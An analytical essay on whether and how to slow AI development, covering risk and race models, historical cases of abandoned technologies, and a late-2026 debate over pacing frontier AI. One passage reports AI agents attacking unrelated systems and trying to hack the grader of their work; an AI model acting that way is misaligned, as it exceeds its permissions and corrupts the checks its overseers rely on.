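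Counting future people can also favour taking more risk. Jones includes them in his model. With infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from assuming that birth rates stay the same, so that the population grows faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling lifespans could justify a risk of up to 50%. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would dispute.

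Jones leaves out the possibility that delay makes AI safer, but says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses, then found in August 2025 that a coding error had kept the model from finding the best choices. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a more cautious result than Bostrom's. It finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but warns that selfish decision-makers would accept more.

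### When two countries would both pause

Critics of a pause often say that no country would stop while its rival continued. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two countries that can either pause work on superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe, or race, with a 15% risk. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and both countries lose *C* in a catastrophe. The variable *σ* measures uncertainty. When it is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

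If the countries are equally capable and one pauses, the other does better to pause as well when

*C* > (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)) × ½ − 1

If one races, the other does better to pause anyway when

*C* > (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × ½ − 1

The table applies these formulas to three cases.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty *σ* | A country pauses if its rival does, when *C* is above | A country pauses even if its rival races, when *C* is above |
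|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first case, two countries will race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both will pause even without an agreement. Between those values, they will pause if each trusts the other to pause, and race otherwise. A mutual pause is easier to keep when the winner's advantage is smaller or there is more uncertainty.

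It is harder to get both countries to pause when one is ahead. Suppose that *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and the leader would win nine times out of ten if both paused. The leader would pause at any *C* above about 1 even if the other country raced, but the weaker country would join only if *C* were above 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the weaker country races, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

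In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one country always wins, so *σ* measures how much luck decides which one. They describe *σ* as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but representing that doubt would require a third outcome in which nobody wins. Two countries that both "pause" still end up with a safe winner, so the pause looks more like slow, careful development than a moratorium.

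They argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would do serious harm, and cite public surveys, the 2023 safety summit in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI. But President Trump has since revoked that order, so official opinion has not moved consistently in that direction.

### Speed limits and the time to catch a cheat

A regulator can also slow a technology without stopping it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, models a company that knows more than its regulator and cares less about harm to others. Both can learn about the technology's effects from wider use or, since some effects take time to appear, from waiting. Wider use is risky because it is irreversible.

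An example with invented numbers shows the value of waiting. Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a benefit of 100 or a harm of 80. Releasing it now is worth 10 on average. If waiting a year would reveal which it is but reduce the benefit by 5%, waiting is worth 47.5 on average, because people could reject the technology if it turned out to be harmful.

The regulator's best rule in this model is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may expand the technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company is keener to expand than society is, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, it has probably learned something that would make society want to slow down too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule does better in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it favours risk. They also prove that, of the rules that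 do equally well in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

The same result holds if people can also use the time to reduce the harm, for example through safety research. But the model has one company and a regulator that can enforce the cap, and the regulator would be unable to enforce it on a rival abroad.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how long a pause between two rival countries could last if either might cheat. In the main example, one country is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but the supply of these ideas shrinks as the gap closes.

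The agreement becomes harder to enforce over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. The other country has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so it needs more inspections.

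The agreement can last only while the necessary inspections cost less than each country gains from the agreement. In the example, this holds for 18.9 months, until the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. Verified safety research by both sides would extend the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of inspections would extend it to 31.8. If inspections cost twice as much, the agreement would not work even at the start. One plan that Gan examines calls for a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these limits.

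These figures are much more exact than the assumptions behind them, but the mechanism is plausible. The catch-up time would stop shrinking if the agreement froze computing power as well as research, though freezing computing power would be much harder for companies that have borrowed heavily to build data centres.

### What the models take for granted

None of these models uses measured risks. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% chance of catastrophe from surveys of experts, whose answers vary widely. Gan takes a 75% chance for development at full speed from a forecasting group's worked example. Bostrom's answer depends largely on how fast safety research lowers the danger of superintelligence, which nobody has measured.

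The models also treat the promised benefit as real. None includes a promoter who exaggerates it to raise money or weaken a rule, although there have been many in the history of dual-use technologies. In the race models, an exaggerated prize has the same effect as a real one until someone discovers the truth. General Electric's fixed-price reactors led utilities to overestimate the benefit in this way for several years.

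Most of the race models assume that making a technology safer slows its development, which is often but not always true. Genentech's artificial insulin genes, for example, were safer and faster to work with than human DNA. The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, while governments face elections and companies have investors to repay.

Dangerous technology races are too rare for a good statistical test of the models, and Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical examples to illustrate their model. But AI companies release new systems several times a year, so researchers could check some of the predictions against the companies' behavior. One prediction is that in a decisive race, companies will spend less time on safety testing when public benchmarks show them nearly level than when one has a clear lead.

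## The search for precedents: when promised technologies were slowed or dropped

Several museums display a Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built. Boeing's competing airliner never got beyond a full-size mock-up because Congress stopped funding it in 1971, and few people remember it. A history of technology that covers only technologies that were built will include many races and few decisions to stop. Anyone who uses such a history to judge whether AI could be slowed will probably be too pessimistic.

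Since 2022, several researchers have looked for cases where a promised technology was slowed or dropped, with AI in mind. People who feared that somebody would build a dangerous AI had often responded by trying to build a safe one first. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people should also consider preventing anyone from building the dangerous one.

### Maas's catalogue

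Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher then at Cambridge, compiled a list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He described it in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal website Verfassungsblog, and in an online comment he put the total at about 160 candidate cases. The table gives his main explanations, with a judgement on whether each example counts as restraint.

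| Explanation | Example | Restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | Weavers worked for about 5,000 years without the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733 | No |
| Doubts about the law | English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries, wrongly believing that Parliament had banned them | Yes, by mistake |
| Taste | American drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones | No |
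| Infighting | Political and bureaucratic quarrels delayed India's nuclear weapons | Mostly no |
| Earlier investment | Money and attention for rule-based AI may have delayed neural networks by decades | No |
| Government policy | Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years | Yes |
| Danger or treaties | The United States gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles and weather warfare | Yes |
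| Danger and cost | The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft | Partly |

One objection is that many of these technologies did not work or were not profitable. Early electric cars had heavy batteries and a short range, which explains their decline at least as well as ideas about masculinity do. Maas also lists DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, whose managers moved their money elsewhere after its work on thinking machines made little progress.

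Maas replies that hindsight makes this objection too easy to raise. Once a government has dropped a technology, later observers tend to assume that it was never viable and that the government would have raced for it if it had been. His best evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, gave up theirs under American pressure, when nobody doubted that atomic bombs worked.

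Many of the cases concern only one country. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, but Americans still built the internet. The total of 160 also does not show how common restraint is, because nobody has counted the technologies that governments could have restrained but did not. Maas says that many cases need further study and that his ratings of the strength of restraint are subjective.

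He is also cautious about AI. He writes that restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it could earn money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies already sell their products, and several of them compete.

### Geoengineering and vaccine trials

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at fewer cases in more depth. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger chose technologies that somebody seemed to have a strong incentive to use. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* summarises three of his studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

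Geoengineering is large-scale intervention in the climate to counteract global warming. Heninger studied one method, spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts its direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and its worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects, such as less solar power and possibly smaller harvests, might cost up to another $100 billion a year.

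Opposition from scientists blocked geoengineering research long before any government had to decide whether to use the technology. Until 2006 a taboo kept publications to one or two a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so public funders rarely supported it, and environmental groups campaigned against each experiment. Opponents could then say that nobody had shown the method to be safe, which was true partly because they had stopped the experiments. This restraint has since weakened, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor tests.

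In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates in a table that the failure to use such trials against COVID-19 led to the loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. In its summary, the group is vaguer, writing only that challenge trials might have made vaccines available over a month earlier, which would have prevented thousands of deaths and avoided losses in the billions or trillions of dollars.

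Even the vaguer estimate depends on how quickly a trial could have started. Researchers first have to prepare the virus and find a safe dose. Britain announced its first COVID-19 challenge study in October 2020 but did not infect a volunteer until March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

Heninger attributes the rarity of these trials to ethics committees, which became a legal requirement for much American medical research in 1974. Committee members have good reason to refuse a trial, however large its benefit, because people will blame them if they approve it and a volunteer dies, while hardly anyone notices if they reject a trial that would have saved thousands of lives.

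AI Impacts admits that it is unclear who could have captured this value, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt its cases. It estimates that a large country that paid for geoengineering would gain only about $10 billion a year, while the rest of the world would get the cooling for free. Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months sooner. In terms of the race models, the prize was huge but the winner's advantage was small, so nobody had much reason to hurry. AI Impacts expects AI's value to be easier to capture, which makes these cases weaker precedents than they seem from the trillions at stake.

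Another essay in the series, AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, disputes the claim that only a worldwide police state could stop AI for long. Heninger argues that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a centre, the work does not simply move abroad. Russia and China relaxed some rules to approve COVID-19 vaccines before the West, but their vaccines were less effective. Most of the worldwide pauses he cites lasted about 50 years.

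Heninger concedes that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping others from copying it, and that AI spreads easily because it is software. His argument about cities is also weaker for AI than for vaccines, because China already has companies that train advanced models.

### Airliners and bombers at Geneva, 1932 to 1934

In the early 1930s many people in Britain expected the next war to begin with a "knock-out blow" from the air, in which hundreds or thousands of bombers would attack London and other cities and might force Britain to surrender within weeks. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) points out that in the same speech Baldwin also spoke favourably of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

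The League of Nations opened a Disarmament Conference in Geneva in February 1932, with a ban on bombers on its agenda. But if every country scrapped its bombers, one with a large airline could put bombs on its airliners and attack neighbours that could not strike back. A conference paper by the League of Nations (1932) listed four kinds of measure for enforcing a ban on bombing, two of which concerned civil aircraft.

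*Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes the boldest plans, under which countries would hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League and keep only light aircraft. The League would run its own air force and airline. France and Spain both submitted plans for an international air force or for international control of civil aviation.

Philip Noel Baker, a British disarmament campaigner, worked out the details of a League air force in 1934. It would have about 1,000 fighters, based in small countries such as Sweden so that no great power could seize them. It would cost up to £20 million a year, a fifth of what European countries were spending on their air forces. He left out bombers because he thought bombing cities would only make the quarrel with the aggressor's people more bitter. He expected fighters to be enough, since the League's pilots would face only converted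 airliners once countries had disbanded their air forces.

Supporters of these plans expected to keep the benefits of flying. A second study by the League of Nations (1932) described international control of airlines as good for both trade and security. Zaidi (2021), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, argues that the British proposals reflected enthusiasm for aviation as well as fear of bombing.

But governments also wanted to develop their own airlines. In February 1933 Britain proposed abolishing military aviation and controlling civil aviation. According to *Regulation of Aviation*, a press report, the American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable. The United States had long distances to cover by air and no enemy bombers within range, so it would have given up a lot for little extra safety.

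Britain's own Air Ministry had doubts too. In a thesis on British disarmament policy, Scovill found that the ministry feared a ban on military aircraft would favour countries with larger airlines, and that France would have too much influence over an international airline. Harold Balfour, a Conservative member of Parliament, wrote in 1935 that Britain must not give up its right to develop civil aviation in its own way.

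Hopes for civil aviation were only one obstacle. Britain wanted to keep some bombers for "police purposes" in remote regions, which meant bombing rebels in places such as Iraq. *War from Air*, a press report from May 1933, describes the uproar this caused among other delegates. Many governments also refused to let the League decide when to go to war. France would not disarm without guarantees against Germany, and Germany demanded equal treatment. Even an agreement on airliners could hardly have survived the collapse of the conference, which Hitler left in October 1933 and which faded out in 1934.

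Airliners turned out to be less dangerous than the delegates feared. By the late 1930s most were so much slower than military aircraft that fighters could easily have shot them down, according to Airminded (2006), Holman's blog about air power. A ban on bombers that let countries keep their fighters might therefore have removed much of the threat without any control of airlines. The delegates could not have known this in 1932, but they made a difficult agreement harder to reach by tying the bomber ban to control of airlines.

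### The American supersonic airliner, 1963 to 1971

President Kennedy announced a programme to build a supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after news that Pan American had taken options on Concorde. Supporters promised that it would cut hours from long flights, and they forecast sales of about 500 aircraft. They also warned that Europe would take over a market American manufacturers had dominated. The Soviet Union was developing its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144. Boeing won the American contract at the end of 1966 with a design larger and faster than Concorde. Boeing and its partners would not take most of the financial risk, so the government agreed to pay about 90% of the cost of two prototypes.

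An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government tested how much of this noise people would tolerate by making more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded a national campaign against the booms in 1967.

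The United States appeared to have lost the race by the time Congress made its decision. The Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968, and Concorde followed in March 1969. President Nixon backed the American programme that September, arguing that somebody would build supersonic airliners and that the only question was whether people would fly in American ones. He did not address the possibility that few people would fly in any supersonic airliner.

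Opponents attacked the aircraft's environmental effects and its cost. Conservation groups objected to sonic booms and airport noise. In March 1971 the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told Congress that exhaust from a large fleet could thin the ozone layer and cause thousands more cases of skin cancer. Economists as different as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy. Senator William Proxmire, who led the campaign in the Senate, asked why taxpayers should help wealthy people cross the Atlantic faster.

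The House of Representatives narrowly voted against further funding on 18 March 1971, and the Senate did the same six days later by 51 votes to 46. Supporters tried to revive the programme in May, but Boeing said restarting it would cost far more than the House had approved, and the Senate refused again. The government had spent roughly $1 billion, and thousands of Boeing workers lost their jobs.

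The United States lost no market by stopping. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde, taking 14 aircraft between them, and the British and French governments never recovered what they had spent on developing it. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978. The rise in oil prices after 1973 hurt Concorde badly because it burned so much fuel. The American government also shrank the market in 1973 by banning civil supersonic flight over land, which closed the routes across the country to Concorde. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal the ban.

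This was real restraint, since Boeing could have built the prototypes and the president wanted them. But it was easier than restraining a profitable technology would have been, because the companies depended on public money and a single vote could stop the work. Danger and cost were both arguments against the airliner, and either might have decided the result, since the Senate majority was only five. Still, a large country dropped out of a visible race while its rivals carried on, and avoided a commercial failure by doing so.

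### Races against rivals who were not racing

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on global risks, argued in 2022 that the United States had run some of its most dangerous races against opponents who were not competing. The scientists who urged it to build an atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. But in June 1942, before anyone had achieved a chain reaction, the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme. The American project continued, and in its peak year it took 0.4% of the country's economic output. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason.

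Belfield's other main case is the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles around 1960, and he adds a similar mistake about bombers. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union built only 93 of the M-4, the bomber that had caused much of the alarm, and its range was too short for the job. Belfield recommends that people who think they are in a race first check whether the other side is racing.

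A reader replied that Belfield had focused on cases that supported his point. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival, as when American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb and it needed four. Belfield agreed that his cases could not show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common, and said he had meant them as a warning. He also thinks the scientists of 1939 had good reason to fear a German bomb, given what they knew.

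His advice is still sound, because finding out what a rival is doing usually costs far less than a crash programme. But better information may come too late. Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed after the German threat had gone, and Belfield notes that the United States did not slow its missile programme when it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union was not ahead.

### What nuclear history can offer AI policy

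Researchers looking for lessons about AI often turn to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison say that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies rather than governments lead its development, and that inspectors cannot easily detect software. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful.

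Historical precedents can supply concepts for thinking about AI. Cold War strategists held that neither superpower would attack if each could destroy the other. Some AI researchers have adapted this idea into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's data centres to deter attempts at dominance through superintelligence. The theory helps to describe the situation even though damaging a data centre is very different from destroying a city.

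In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Countries that are behind in AI may likewise reject a treaty that freezes another country's lead. Soviet spies also infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, so an AI developer should not count on a secret lead to give it time for safety work just before it finishes its system.

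Hatz adds that the old proposals make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since serious politicians once considered giving an international body a monopoly over nuclear technology. The proposals may do that, but they offer little evidence that such a plan would work for AI, because the nuclear monopoly was never created and the proposal to put aircraft under the League also failed.

The nuclear comparison is least useful as a source of institutions to copy. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but its inspectors account for physical material, and AI has no exact equivalent. Advanced chips come closest because few companies can make them, but they give off no radiation that inspectors could detect. Once a model is trained, anyone who obtains a copy can also use it without repeating the training. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, adds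 that governments have shown no interest in creating an agency as elaborate as the nuclear one.

Hatz's selection of works probably favours the comparison, because she included only those that studied nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Her standard of usefulness is also generous, since a nuclear policy counts as a model if it suits AI and as a lesson if it does not. Both can help a policymaker, but hardly any comparison could fail by that standard. Historians also cannot test whether Stalin would have accepted a different American offer in 1946.

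## The call to slow AI, September to December 2026: what the promise does to the politics

Anthropic was already selling some of the world's most capable AI models when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, whereas Boeing had no finished supersonic airliner to sell when the Senate stopped the American program.

Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the promise that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", speed up economic growth and help democracy. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He nevertheless argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, though someone with this history could easily have argued that every month of delay means more deaths.

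The deadline had also become easier to check than in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The 5 to 10 years now seem to start in September 2026 rather than when "powerful AI" arrives, so the cures would be due between 2031 and 2036.

### The case for pacing

Amodei proposes slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, which he calls pacing. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

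Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Each model can then speed up the next, and he fears that models will improve faster than people can learn to understand and control them.

An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, also alarmed Amodei. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. They also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can misbehave together, but the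 forecast for 2027 is much less certain.

He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators, from a group such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check the training process as well as the finished model, much as some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
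3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself at once to admitting evaluators, the only step a company can take alone.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, had already asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei still thinks this "made little sense". The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

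His argument fits Bostrom's model, in which waiting is worthwhile only while research is lowering the danger. But it addresses only part of the 2023 letter, which also called for time to write shared safety rules, set up outside audits and strengthen government oversight. That work could have started without a dangerous model. In 2026 Amodei was asking for much the same things, but by his own estimate there was far less time left to put them in place.

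### What the November sequel added

By November Amodei wanted legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for it. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limits resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable cap, but they would not bind a Chinese developer.

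He also objects that people usually ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks as if those risks were fixed, when developers can change them by how they train and test their models and whether they hold them back. This is a fair criticism of Jones's simplest model, in which every year of using AI carries the same chance of extinction. It also strengthens the case for delay, because changing the risks takes time.

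Yet he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if he ever stopped believing this.

These are reasons not to want a pause, but they do not show that one is impossible, unless he means that authoritarian states would refuse to join. If they did refuse, the same objection would apply to a strict speed limit, which also lets a rival gain ground, only more slowly.

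### Rivals, customers and critics

The first replies from other companies were encouraging. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both endorsed the call to cooperate on slowing down, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But an endorsement commits a company to little. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, and he launched an AI company that same year.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed coordination across the industry. According to Fortune, Meta was planning to spend up to $145 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, so it could use a slowdown among its rivals to catch up. That gives them a reason to hesitate even if they all want to slow down.

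Competition law was another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. As the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

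Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to help American computer companies keep up with Japan. Amodei wanted similar relief so that companies could slow down together. Antitrust law does not prevent a company from admitting embedded evaluators, because doing so requires no agreement with its rivals.

Some critics see the proposal as self-serving. A company near the front benefits if new rules slow everyone behind it, and Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to bend regulation to its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not explain well why Anthropic accepted evaluators before anyone required its rivals to.

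Other critics think Anthropic itself is going too fast. Shortly before the September essay appeared, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore recounts.

### Washington, Beijing and the American lead

President Trump at first dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, calling them a "hoax" on 14 September (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He objected to slowing down, arguing that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Some Democrats took the other side, including Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had compulsory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026).

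Trump's tone softened during the autumn. In October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

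The administration did move towards one of Amodei's steps, embedded evaluators. He writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar measures across the industry. A company that admits evaluators has not promised to slow down, but outsiders would need that access to check whether it had kept such a promise.

Beijing's response was mixed. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both sides benefit from learning early about a runaway system, whichever is ahead. The Communist Party's theory journal published its warning in November, but Zhipu had raised its money for self-improving AI in the same month as Amodei's first essay.

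Amodei says that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing, but this depends on what China does. If American companies are nine months ahead and take a year longer than they otherwise would to reach some critical ability, Chinese companies that keep their pace will get there three months before them. If something delays the Chinese companies by a year as well, the American lead stays at nine months.

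A nine-month lead is therefore too short to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from keeping the restrictions on chip exports or from an agreement with China, both of which he wants. Chinese companies might slow down somewhat anyway if they depend on American ideas, as in Gan's model. But the restrictions could make an agreement harder to reach if Chinese officials see them as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

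### The patients who would wait

The moral objection to slowing down is that sick people would die waiting for cures, as Andreessen argued in his manifesto. Amodei makes the point more mildly, writing that failing to build AI "deprives humanity of benefits", and the story of his father makes the loss easy to imagine.

About 62 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a slowdown that postponed this by a year would mean that about 31 million people died who could have lived. But that is only about 0.4% of the world's population. Judged only by the number of lives, the year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points.

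Nobody knows how much a year of safety research would lower that chance, but the assumed toll of 31 million lives is probably too high. Under pacing, biologists could keep using existing models to look for drugs, hospitals could keep using software that reads mammograms, and drugs already in trials would not be delayed. The slowdown would hold back only treatments that need a more powerful model, and those would still have to go through clinical trials.

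Emma Pierson, a computer scientist, gave a more personal reply in The Atlantic, writing that she would rather risk cancer than see AI move this fast. People who make the cost-of-delay argument usually speak on behalf of patients, but Pierson's reply shows that not everyone who might need a cure wants it whatever the risk. Someone with six months to live might well disagree with her. But neither of them can decide for everyone else, because an AI disaster would also kill people who had never agreed to take that risk.

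### What Americans told the pollsters

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before Amodei said so. In May, 71% held this view in an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, also from before the essay, reported that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was growing too fast, while only 6% thought it was growing too slowly.

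The figures were much the same after the essay. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. In another September poll, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). These polls do not show whether Amodei changed anyone's mind, because differences in wording and sampling could explain the spread between them.

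Questions about what to do gave less consistent results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered adults four options for American AI companies. 47% preferred that the companies slow down, and 30% that they "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated".

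Politico's poll of more than 2,000 adults that month found more support for stopping. Landymore reports that 48% agreed AI was now advanced enough for developers to pause. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue because of AI's potential benefits. Among Trump voters the split was 44% to 40%. These two answers account for about 85% of each group, so if the poll offered a middle option, few people chose it. Many people who chose a pause would probably be content with a slower pace if that were an option.

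*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding from the same poll that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce the risk.

A smaller online poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September whether they prioritized safety or innovation. Its margin of error was 4 points. The table shows its result alongside the others.

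| What the question mentioned | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI alone | 64% too fast, 8% too slow | Labow |
| Safety or innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation | *Trump and AI* |
| Safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% in favour, 9% against | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A pause, or continuing for the benefits | Harris voters 58% to 28%, Trump voters 44% to 40% | Landymore |
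| Slowing down and perhaps falling behind | Split | Goddard |

Poll respondents overwhelmingly favor caution when asked about safety, but their support is weaker when the question includes what the country might lose. The difference is largest among Republicans. In the likely-voter poll, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation, but Trump voters were almost evenly divided when asked to choose between a pause and AI's benefits.

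This comparison is only suggestive, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. "Innovation" is a vaguer word than "benefits", and a pause is a stronger measure than a safety standard. A survey experiment could separate these effects by asking one sample the same question about slowing AI, after randomly assigning people to read about possible cures, the danger, China, or nothing. Any large difference between the groups would then come from what they had read.

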